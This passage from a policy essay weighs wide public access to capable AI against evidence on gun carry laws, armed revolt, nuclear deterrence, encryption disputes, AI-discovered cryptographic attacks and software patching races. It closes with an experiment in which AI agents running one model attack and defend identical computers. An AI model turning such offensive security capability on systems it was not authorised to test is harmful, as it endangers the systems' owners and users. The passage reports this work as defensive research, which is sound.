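Adding eight years of data, during which 16 more states changed their laws, reversed the estimated effect on violent crime from a decrease to an increase. A second kind of model, which estimates changes in the trend of crime, still showed improvements with data through 2000. But these came mainly from drops about nine years after a law passed, which is a strangely long delay for a deterrent. The committee concluded that the evidence could not establish whether the laws affected crime in either direction. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, dissented because he thought the evidence still supported a fall in murder.

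Donohue and colleagues used a different method, called synthetic control. For each of 33 states that adopted a law between 1981 and 2007, they built a weighted average of other states whose crime had followed a similar path before the law, then measured how far the state's crime diverged from that average. In the final version of the paper, Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2019) report that violent crime was 13–15% higher after ten years than it would have been without the law. The estimate for murder was also positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

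Moody and Marvell (2019), in *Do Right to Carry Laws Increase Violent Crime?*, called these results fragile and most likely wrong. The effect in the ordinary before-and-after model disappeared when they stopped weighting states by population, and when they applied the synthetic control method themselves, they found that crime fell in more states than it rose. Weighting is defensible, since without it Wyoming counts as much as Texas, but an effect that depends on it isn't very reliable. *State Level Firearm Concealed Carry Legislation and Rates of Homicide* (2019) also found no significant association between looser laws and violent crime.

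VerBruggen (2022), in *More Guns, Same Amount of Crime?*, says it would be odd if guns raised violent crime without raising homicide, since they are supposed to make violence deadlier. Police also record homicides far more reliably than assaults, which make up much of the violent-crime total. VerBruggen suspects that both sides have exaggerated, partly because much violence takes place among young criminals who couldn't legally carry guns anyway.

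Newer research points more strongly to harm from shall-issue laws. The research organisation RAND had judged their effects uncertain, but it upgraded its evidence rating for concealed-carry laws in *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023). The last scheduled edition of its review, which draws on 207 studies (RAND, 2026), goes beyond violent crime in general. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that this edition found "supportive" evidence, RAND's highest grade, that shall-issue laws also increase total homicides and firearm homicides. If that is right, VerBruggen's puzzle is largely resolved.

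There is also better evidence of how right-to-carry laws cause harm. In *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?*, Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied 217 large cities over 41 years and found that after the laws took effect, gun theft rose by 50% and the share of violent crimes that police solved fell by 9–18%. In *Guns in Public*, Parker looked at eleven states that stopped requiring permits between 2015 and 2019. Within a year, violent crime rose by about 7% and assaults with firearms by about 12%, but assaults with other weapons and property crime did not change significantly. Parker therefore did not find the shift from violent crime to property crime that Lott and Mustard took as a sign of deterrence. However, Parker's states were less urban than the country as a whole, and one year is a short time to measure the effects.

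Wider carrying of guns has probably made Americans somewhat less safe, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The large deterrent effect that Lott and Mustard reported looks very unlikely. Some criminals may have been deterred, but not enough to outweigh the theft, quarrels and extra work for the police. These laws concern guns in public places, so the studies don't settle whether a gun at home keeps burglars away.

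### Madison's militia

James Madison made the classic argument for arms as a check on government in *Federalist* No. 46 (1788), one of the essays urging Americans to ratify their Constitution. He asked readers to suppose that the new federal government raised an army to oppress them. He estimated that no country could support a standing army of more than about one person in a hundred, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. A militia of nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose them, outnumbering the soldiers by at least 16 to one and carrying much the same muskets.

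Even in Madison's original argument, equal weapons protect people who already have some way of acting together. State governments that people trusted would appoint the militia's officers and direct it. Madison was unsure whether the peoples of Europe could overthrow their rulers with arms alone, but confident that they could if they also had local governments of their own choosing.

The United States still keeps well under 1% of its people in its armed forces, but a citizen with a rifle is no longer equal to a soldier, who can now call on air support. The limit on an army's size also depends on armies being made up of people, so AI could weaken that limit.

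Revolts over the last century are one test of how much weapons matter. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal and visibly helped bring that about. By this standard, 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

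Their explanation is that far more people will join a strike or a march than a guerrilla band. The average nonviolent campaign had over 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. Large and varied crowds are more likely to include the relatives and neighbours of soldiers and officials, who may then refuse orders. A government needs thousands of people to obey it, and protesters gain power by interrupting that obedience. Matching the army's weapons can make soldiers less likely to refuse orders, because soldiers under fire tend to stay loyal to one another.

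Chenoweth and Stephan labelled each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent. Critics have challenged this coding, and some of the labels are debatable. The Iranian revolution of 1977–79 counts as nonviolent, although armed guerrillas fought in its last days. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley, in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), found that riots as well as peaceful protests were associated with steps towards political freedom. If so, stone-throwing crowds may account for a good part of the success that Chenoweth and Stephan attribute to nonviolence. But crowds armed with stones are still far from parity with an army.

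The record may also be missing failed nonviolent campaigns. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may leave no trace, while a failed insurgency is usually recorded. Missing failures could explain the whole gap in success rates, but lowering the nonviolent rate from 53% to 26% would take about one missing failure for every nonviolent campaign on record.

The harder problem is that people may take up arms where peaceful protest has no chance. Violent campaigns would then fail more often even if violence worked just as well as peaceful protest. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction can be complete.

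Nonviolent campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reported that fewer than 34% had succeeded since 2010, down from 65% in the 1990s. It attributed the decline partly to smaller campaigns and to governments that had learned how to handle them. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%, so armed revolt has not become a better substitute.

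### When everyone's defence looks like an attack

States have no police to protect them from each other, and each has to guess what its neighbours' weapons are for. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the standard account of the resulting security dilemma. When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours become less safe and arm in turn, and all of them can end up worse off even though none wanted a war.

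Jervis argued that the severity of the problem depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, even peaceful states have reason to strike first. If defence has the advantage and states can buy plainly defensive weapons, such as fortifications, they can protect themselves without alarming anyone. Handguns are hard to identify as defensive or offensive, because a stranger's gun looks the same whatever the stranger intends. AI varies in how easily the two uses can be told apart. A login key is plainly defensive, but a model that searches software for flaws works the same way whether its user means to fix them or exploit them.

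Nuclear weapons can't stop an attack, but they can deter one if enough would survive it to destroy the attacker's cities. Jervis therefore treated nuclear weapons as equivalent to defensive weapons if they can survive a first strike and hit cities but can't destroy the other side's missiles. Two states that have only weapons of this kind can both feel safe.

Kenneth Waltz concluded from this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that a slow spread to more countries might make the world more peaceful. He thought that leaders can miscalculate who will win a conventional war, but that anyone can see what a few warheads would do to a capital city, so a small force is enough to deter a large one. This is Friedman's argument about the old lady, applied to nations. On this view, a country with a few dozen warheads that would survive an attack does not need to match a rival's thousands.

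Waltz argued that nuclear deterrence works only if some weapons can survive an attack, their survival does not depend on firing them quickly in response to what may be a false alarm, and nobody can use them by accident or without authority.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a book they first published together in 1995, doubted that real governments would meet these conditions. He argued that Waltz treated a state as a single careful person, when armed forces run on routines and have interests of their own. Officers tend to view preventive war favorably, and they don't always spend money on making sure weapons could survive an attack. Accidents happen even in rich and experienced countries. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan described how, during the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida because someone was running a test tape.

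The historical record partly supports each side. No nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons on another, as Waltz would expect. But in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan fought a war over Kargil in Kashmir that killed about a thousand people or more. The record also covers too few decades and too few states to rule out, say, a 1% annual chance of disaster. At that rate, even 80 years would pass without one about 45% of the time.

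### Which conditions survive among millions

Waltz and Sagan disagreed about whether deterrence works among a few governments. The requirements for deterrence are much harder to meet when everyone has the weapon.

| What deterrence needs | Nuclear-armed states | Armed strangers on a street | Millions of people with capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known attacker | Usually: missiles can be tracked | Usually: the victim sees the robber | Often missing: an online attack can come from anywhere |
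| An ability to retaliate that survives the attack | Yes, for instance from submarines | Weak: the robber chooses the moment | Weak: few victims have a lawful way to strike back |
| Few parties | Nine states | No | No |
| Something the attacker fears to lose | Cities, armies, the government itself | Usually | Varies: a swindler abroad risks little |

Deterrence becomes much harder simply because more parties are armed. Nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, few enough for diplomats to study each one and set up telephone lines between capitals, while a million people form about 500 billion pairs. Deterrence also has to work on everyone who could attack. Even if only one person in a million can't be deterred, a weapon owned by 100 million people will still have 100 willing users.

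Some attackers don't care what happens to them. Donohue and colleagues cite an FBI study of 160 "active shooter" incidents between 2000 and 2013. Unarmed citizens ended 21 of them by restraining the attacker, while an armed private citizen who wasn't a security guard ended only one, and he was a serving Marine. Unarmed bystanders are much more common than armed ones, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, but it gives little support to the idea that armed bystanders stop such attackers.

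When the adversary is a government or a large company, the victim often knows who did the harm, and the offender has a great deal to lose. But a lone person has no means of retaliating that the offender would notice. Comparable AI could help that person write a lawsuit or expose a scandal. These work through courts, newspapers and voters, so much of the deterrence would come from institutions that already exist.

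### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay on AI proliferation, argues that if advanced AI makes very destructive weapons cheap and nothing can stop them, only mutual threats can restrain their use, and such threats break down as the number of parties grows. Its author would therefore leave the most dangerous capabilities to a central authority, probably the American and Chinese governments, and let the public use AI with those capabilities removed. As for the public's safety from that authority, the author expects at least a few of the people in charge to be generous, and their own access to terrible weapons to stop rivals from overruling them.

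A reader, replying in the spirit of Madison, argues the opposite: the powerful exploited ordinary people until firearms let a peasant shoot a knight, and democracy rests on this "threat-value". The reader adds that people enjoy dominating others, so nobody should count on the generosity of a few rulers. On this view, cheap weapons that favour attack are good as long as small groups can use them to hurt the strongest powers but not to defeat them.

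The reply is right that people who live well only because a ruler is kind are not safe. North Korea, the essay's own example of a regime that nuclear weapons protect, shows how little such weapons do for the people living under it. But the reply's remedy doesn't follow. A peasant who can use a weapon against a knight can also use it against other peasants. And if threat-value depended mainly on weapons, armed revolts should have done better than they have. Chenoweth and Stephan's data suggest that ordinary people have threatened governments most effectively by refusing in large numbers to cooperate, though that may stop working if AI lets rulers do without their cooperation.

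In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang borrow directly from nuclear strategy, but they don't recommend giving everyone powerful AI. They propose that rival states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Their plan involves a few governments and large targets that are hard to hide, such as data centres. They combine it with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, whom they don't expect threats to deter.

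The gun figures shouldn't be applied to AI. Much of the harm from carrying guns comes from people shooting in a moment of anger and from thieves stealing the guns. Most harmful uses of AI take at least some planning, and a thief has no need to steal a model that anyone can download. The way criminals adapt to armed victims is a better guide, since people who attack with AI can also study a defence and change their methods.

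The largest difference is that a gun or a warhead protects its owner mainly by threatening someone, while much defensive AI can protect people without threatening anyone. A filter that recognises a fraudulent message can delete it just as well when the sender is anonymous, unafraid of retaliation and one of thousands.

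## Encryption available to everyone

Encryption is the best historical case for giving the public the same tools governments have. It scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and unlike a gun, it protects its owner without threatening anyone. Until the 1970s, strong encryption was used almost entirely by armies, diplomats and spies. Today nearly everyone with a phone uses algorithms that the US government also uses to protect its secrets.

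### Why the weaker side can win

Most phones and websites use the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the US government adopted in 2001. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, which allows 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10.8 trillion years to try them all. Even with a million times as much computing power, the attacker would need over 10 million years. The person being attacked needs only a phone, which can encrypt a message in a tiny fraction of a second.

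Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the user's, so small differences in key length matter enormously.

| Key length | Where people used it | Time to try every key at 10^18 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Software that US companies could easily export in the early 1990s | About a millionth of a second |
| 56 bits | The US government's standard from 1977 | 0.07 seconds |
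| 80 bits | The Clipper chip, proposed in 1993 | 14 days |
| 128 bits | AES | 10.8 trillion years |

A citizen who wants to keep a secret from an intelligence agency therefore needs an equally good algorithm, but not equal computers, staff or money. This is like having model parity without compute parity, which is enough for encryption, though not for most contests.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying every key. Cryptographers gain confidence in that assumption by publishing their algorithms and inviting everyone to attack them. Publishing an algorithm doesn't make its users less safe, because only the key has to stay secret.

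### The American dispute

In the early 1990s, US export law classed encryption software with weapons. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and could easily get one only for software with short keys. Many companies didn't want to make two versions of each product, so they sold Americans the weaker encryption too.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption for email. PGP used public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had secretly invented the method in the early 1970s, a few years before American academics published the same idea. Copies of PGP soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal investigators examined for about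 three years whether Zimmermann had exported it illegally, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which foreigners could buy and scan.

In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with a strong algorithm that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed in secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with a court order could get both halves. Nobody would have to use the chip, but the government hoped its own purchases would make it the standard.

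Each Clipper chip sent a block of data with the call that police could use to work out the key for that call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless this block contained a valid checksum, a number used to check that data is intact. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, pointed out that the checksum was only 16 bits long and so had 65,536 possible values. Someone could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on his test equipment. They could then use the NSA's strong encryption while the police received a block they could not use to find the key. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government eventually abandoned the scheme.

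The export rules lasted longer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he would need an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 an appeal court panel ruled that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

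Technology and business had also undermined the controls. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and internet shopping needed secure encryption. From January 2000, companies could export strong encryption to most countries after a single government review, and programmers could put source code online if they notified the government.

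The controls had done little to stop determined foreigners from getting PGP, and they had left many ordinary users with weak protection. Some of the damage remained after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the short keys of the export era, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### The case for access and the reply

Police and intelligence agencies object that strong encryption prevents courts from obtaining evidence. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), a British government spokesperson said that judges can already authorise searches of a criminal's home, parcels and car, and that "The online world is no different." This argument became stronger in the 2010s, when phone and messaging companies began to turn encryption on by default. Before that, criminals needed some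 skill and forethought to hide their messages, and many lacked both.

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), the best-known reply, argued that no one knew how to build access for the police without making everybody less secure. Blaze was one of its fifteen authors. Well-designed messaging systems delete each key soon after using it, so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Guaranteed access would require someone to keep those keys, or copies of the messages, and spies and criminals would target whoever kept them. It would also make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. And a company that gives access to one government will find it hard to refuse others.

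The authors had no proof that safe access is impossible. In a passage that Statewatch quotes, they asked officials for a "concrete technical proposal" that others could examine. Martin recounts that GCHQ officials made a more specific case in 2018, arguing that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the police had access.

Several cases support the fear that intruders will exploit a third party's access to private communications. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in a Greek phone network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at about 25 organisations, including US government departments. In 2024 US officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The officials advised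 people to use encrypted messaging. Third-party access doesn't always lead to disaster, though. Apple holds the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts, and no mass theft of those keys has come to light.

### Apple in Britain

The current British dispute is about Advanced Data Protection (ADP), an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. With ADP on, only the user's own devices hold the keys to most of the user's data, including backups and photos, so Apple can't read it even if a court orders it to. Apple withdrew ADP from British users in February 2025. It had received a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators.

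A court filing later described an order that covered iCloud customers worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Senior American officials objected publicly. The UK then reportedly withdrew one notice and issued another, believed to apply only to British users, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains.

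For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that one did and found that the government had not shown that admitting it would damage national security. The tribunal has yet to consider whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing is expected in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, new users in Britain still could not turn on ADP, and Apple had not set a deadline by which existing users must turn it off.

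The British government has not needed to break AES because it has power over the company that most people rely on to encrypt their data with it. Giving those people an AI as capable as GCHQ's would not restore Apple's Advanced Data Protection (ADP), but a fairly modest AI could show them how to encrypt their files before uploading them.

### Scanning messages in the European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse, often called Chat Control, that would have let the authorities order scanning even of end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and recipient have the keys to read these messages, so scanning them would require client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks each message before encrypting it. By November 2025 the member states had dropped compulsory scanning from their negotiating position, but critics quoted in Tsai (2025),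 *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, expected companies to come under pressure to scan "voluntarily".

Temporary EU rules let companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028, unless the messages are end-to-end encrypted. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators had provisionally agreed to keep encrypted messages out of the permanent law too. The European Parliament also wants searches to target particular users and require prior approval.

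That provisional agreement now looks less secure. A document leaked on 1 December 2026 shows that Ireland, which chairs the member states' side of the talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (Breyer, 2026, *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). Negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but on 2 December they still disagreed on important points.

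How intrusive scanning is depends partly on what the software looks for. To find known images of abuse, it compares pictures with a list. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, says that this works and preserves privacy. To find new images or adults grooming children, software has to judge what a picture or conversation means, and it will sometimes be wrong. Software that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 would flag 100,000 innocent messages a day on a service that carries a billion. Better AI could reduce the errors, but would also make it cheaper for a government to search everybody's messages for something else. A group of cryptographers and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device.

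### Getting round encryption

Anyone who controls a phone can read the encrypted messages it receives, because the phone has to decrypt them for its owner. Pegasus, a spying program that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, can take over a phone without its owner tapping on anything and copy the decrypted messages. Police can also seize a phone and guess its passcode. A six-digit passcode has only a million possibilities, so trying them all at ten guesses a second would take 28 hours, however long the encryption key is. Phone makers therefore delay and limit guesses, but other companies sell police ways around those limits.

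Encryption also usually leaves metadata exposed, including who contacted whom, when and from where. A call to a cancer clinic followed by a call to a life insurer reveals a good deal, even if no one else hears the conversations. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." AI makes metadata more useful to governments because software can search millions of people's records for patterns that no team of analysts would have time to find.

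In some countries the authorities can demand the key. British law allows up to two years in prison for refusing to hand it over, and up to five in cases involving national security or child abuse. American courts disagree about when the right against self-incrimination allows a person to withhold a passcode.

All these methods except metadata analysis and scanning usually take effort for each target. A government that can read unencrypted traffic can search a million people's messages almost as easily as one person's, but seizing a million phones is much harder than seizing one. Encryption has protected most people from mass surveillance much better than it has protected any one person whom a government badly wants to watch. AI that made it easy to hack phones in large numbers would weaken that protection even if the encryption itself remained unbroken.

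### Did the police lose their sight?

Police did not suffer the general loss of capability that officials feared in the 1990s. Neumann and his co-authors, in a shorter version of *Keys Under Doormats*, say that investigators instead found "new and more effective means of accessing vastly larger quantities of data". They were campaigning against police access to encrypted data, but the point is hard to dispute. Phones record their owners' movements, and most people leave photos, emails and search histories with companies that can hand them over.

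According to figures published by American courts, they authorised about 3,600 wiretaps in 2013, and state investigators reported meeting encryption in 41 and failing to read it in nine. By the late 2010s, investigators were failing to read encrypted communications in well over a hundred wiretaps a year, out of roughly 3,000. These figures understate how often encryption hinders investigators, because police seldom ask for a wiretap that they expect to be useless. The FBI, however, overstated the problem when it said that it had failed to open nearly 7,800 locked devices in a single year. It admitted in 2018 that it had miscounted, and news reports put the true number at between 1,000 and 2,000.

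Police have also had some of their greatest successes against criminals who paid for special encrypted phones. French and Dutch investigators broke into one such network, EncroChat, in 2020, and Europol counted more than 6,500 resulting arrests worldwide over the next three years. The FBI secretly ran another network, Anom, which let police read its customers' messages.

The clearest loss is in reports of child abuse, because companies can't report abuse in messages they can't read. The US clearing house for these reports received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies combine related reports. Counted by incident, the 2024 figure was about 29 million, still a large drop. Some of the missing reports would have been duplicates or useless to the police, but some would probably have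 led them to children in danger.

### HAWK and the cost of breaking a scheme

A better method of attack can remove the protection of a long key without more computers. In July 2026 AI found such a method against HAWK, a digital signature scheme that lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, then available only to selected organisations, found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

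HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it in an attack, but they did not know whether one could be found efficiently. Mythos Preview found one, though one copy of the model rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The researcher who supervised them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

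The figures for the smallest version come from Anthropic, and those for the larger two from *Beyond LWE* (2026).

| Version of HAWK | Estimated cost of finding the key, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

A server with 96 processor cores could now recover a HAWK-256 key in under four hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The larger versions remained impractical to break. The attack on HAWK-512 still needs 2^108 steps, which would take about 10 million years at 10^18 steps a second. HAWK's designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. They withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack.

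Nobody was harmed, because the reviewers found the attack before anyone was using HAWK to protect anything, and Anthropic told the designers in June. If a hostile government had found the attack after HAWK came into use, it might have spent years getting closer to forging signatures while everyone else thought them safe. A late discovery is even worse for an encryption scheme, because an attacker can record messages now and read them once someone finds a method. Replacing the scheme doesn't protect messages already sent.

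The people testing HAWK needed a frontier model, but its future users did not, because they would have received a replacement in a software update. This kind of protection depends on the single best effort. Reviewers with weaker AI might have missed the flaw, so Howard's argument for letting many independent experts work with the strongest models applies well here.

Mythos Preview's other main result was an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still wholly impractical, and it doesn't break the full cipher. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. If this pattern continues, a shortage of people to check results may limit defenders sooner than a shortage of AI.

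In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), five models together broke 14 schemes at full strength. Only two had a real design flaw, and most of the others had errors in the code or the written specification. But the mathematics isn't entirely settled. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) gives attacks on seven other families of lattice schemes in which the attacker's work grows more slowly than exponentially as keys get longer. The paper leaves to later work how much computation the attacks would need in practice. If such attacks became practical, longer keys would give users of those schemes less extra protection than they expect.

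### Which of these properties AI shares

| What made wide access to encryption protective | Does general-purpose AI share it? |
|---|---|
| Using it costs almost nothing, and defeating it costs vastly more | For a few tasks, but not in general |
| An attacker with far more computing power gains almost nothing | Mostly no: more copies can search for more flaws or send more scams |
| It is of little use for attacking people, apart from ransomware, which locks victims' files | No: a model that finds flaws can help fix them or exploit them |
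| Outsiders can test it thoroughly, because publishing the method gives nothing away | Partly: outsiders can study open-weight models, but can't rule out hidden faults |
| It works by default, so users need no skill | It could, if companies build protective AI into phones and email |
| Anyone can copy and run it | Partly: copying an open-weight model is easy, but running many copies is expensive |

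The first three properties let a citizen with a phone protect themselves against an intelligence agency, and general-purpose AI mostly lacks them. The last property helps explain why the US government failed to stop the spread of PGP, a program small enough to print in a book. Limiting access to a frontier model may be easier, at least until someone releases or steals a comparable one.

AI can help people build tools that do have the first three properties, such as better encryption or software proven to be free of certain errors. Anyone can then use those tools, including people without AI.

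## Software flaws and who gets protected

Encryption doesn't protect people once an intruder controls their phone, and intruders often get control through software flaws. To fix a flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maker has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Stronger AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others, and an ordinary person can do little at most of them, with or without AI.

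For example, in March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, published a patch for a serious flaw. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, failed to install it on one of its sites. Starting in May, intruders used the flaw to copy the personal records of about 147 million people. The flaw was on Equifax's computers, so those people could not have fixed it with any AI of their own.

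| Step | What stronger AI gives attackers | What it gives defenders | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | A faster search across more products | The same, and the maker can search before release | The maker, or researchers who report to it |
| Writing the attack or the patch | A working attack in less time | A patch in less time, though someone must check that it breaks nothing | The maker |
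| Installing the patch | More chances to strike before users install it | Some help with testing and scheduling | Whoever runs the computer |

### Finding flaws

Secret software flaws lasted a long time before people used AI to find them. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 of them and found that they stayed secret for almost seven years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 6% of them. When searchers so rarely find the same flaws, attackers have plenty to use, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's flaw-finding model. If attackers and defenders now search with similar AI, they should find more of the same flaws, and a secret flaw should lose its value sooner.

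The best early test of automated defence was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code with no human help. They found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11. A task cost about $152 on average, and a patch took about 45 minutes. The contest had no attackers, so it didn't test whether the systems could repair flaws before somebody exploited them. But the systems used far weaker models than those of late 2026, and the teams agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use.

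Software makers have since gone much further. Some got early access to a frontier model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June. Makers can also search for flaws before they release software. In an example from *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Google's AI found a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it before it reached the public.

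A person's own AI might find a flaw in their browser or phone too, but it usually couldn't repair the product. Phones run only software that the maker has approved, and the code of many products is secret. The person would have to send a report and wait. Reports from thousands of people using mediocre AI can make things worse. The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January 2026 because they were receiving so many worthless ones written by AI. A few researchers with excellent models are more useful for finding and reporting flaws than many people with mediocre ones.

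### From patch to installation

Real figures show the same problem as the earlier invented race between patch and attack. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time from a patch's release to attackers first using the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 survey of data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on an official American list of those under attack. If a patch takes 45 minutes to write and 55 days to install, and attacks begin after five days, AI that writes patches ten times faster hardly helps.

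These averages cover only flaws that attackers used, and attackers never use most published flaws. But the gap is large, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects it to grow. According to DIGIT, the NCSC said in its assessment of AI threats up to 2027 that AI would almost certainly further shorten the time from disclosure to attack.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what the maker changed. Suppose an organisation installs patches every *T* days, patches come out at random times, and attackers need *a* days to turn a new patch into an attack. If *a* is less than *T*, the organisation is open to attack for an average of (*T* − *a*)²/(2*T*) days per patch.

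| Attackers need | Days exposed per patch, installing monthly | Installing fortnightly | Installing daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 days | 12.2 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 1 day | 14.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2.4 hours | 14.9 | 6.9 | 0.4 |

The time in the first row is close to the three weeks that Ablon and Bogart found it took to build an attack from a known flaw. At that speed, installing patches every two weeks was good enough. If an attack takes three days, the same schedule leaves systems exposed for a time after most patches are released, while daily installation does not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* therefore argues that slow organisations can't make themselves safe by catching up with today's best defenders, because attackers will be faster by then.

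When AI helps software makers find and patch more flaws, people who install the patches right away become safer. Those who update slowly are more exposed than before, because they still have the flaws and attackers now know where to look.

A person's own AI can help at this step without being very capable. It can turn on automatic updates, point out that the maker of an old router no longer supports it, and replace reused passwords. Many people could do much of this themselves with a printed checklist.

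When people run software that their own AI wrote, nobody else will look for flaws in it or send them a patch. If their AI is weaker than the attackers', it may miss flaws that the attackers' AI finds. Companies that host such programs could check them for all their customers. Where they don't, the need to find these flaws is one of the better arguments for giving individuals strong AI.

### The same model on both sides

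Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defense between sides with roughly equal AI. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. On each team, one agent defended a computer with known types of flaw while another attacked the other team's identical computer.

| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
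|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent broke into the other computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It patched a flaw and kept every service running throughout | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both, and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

When any patch counts as a success, defence succeeds significantly more often than attack (54.3% against 28.3%). That lead disappears when defenders must also keep services running. More than half of the teams that patched something failed this test, sometimes because the agent broke something unrelated to the flaw. The stricter measure is more realistic, because a hospital can't accept a repair that stops its appointment system.

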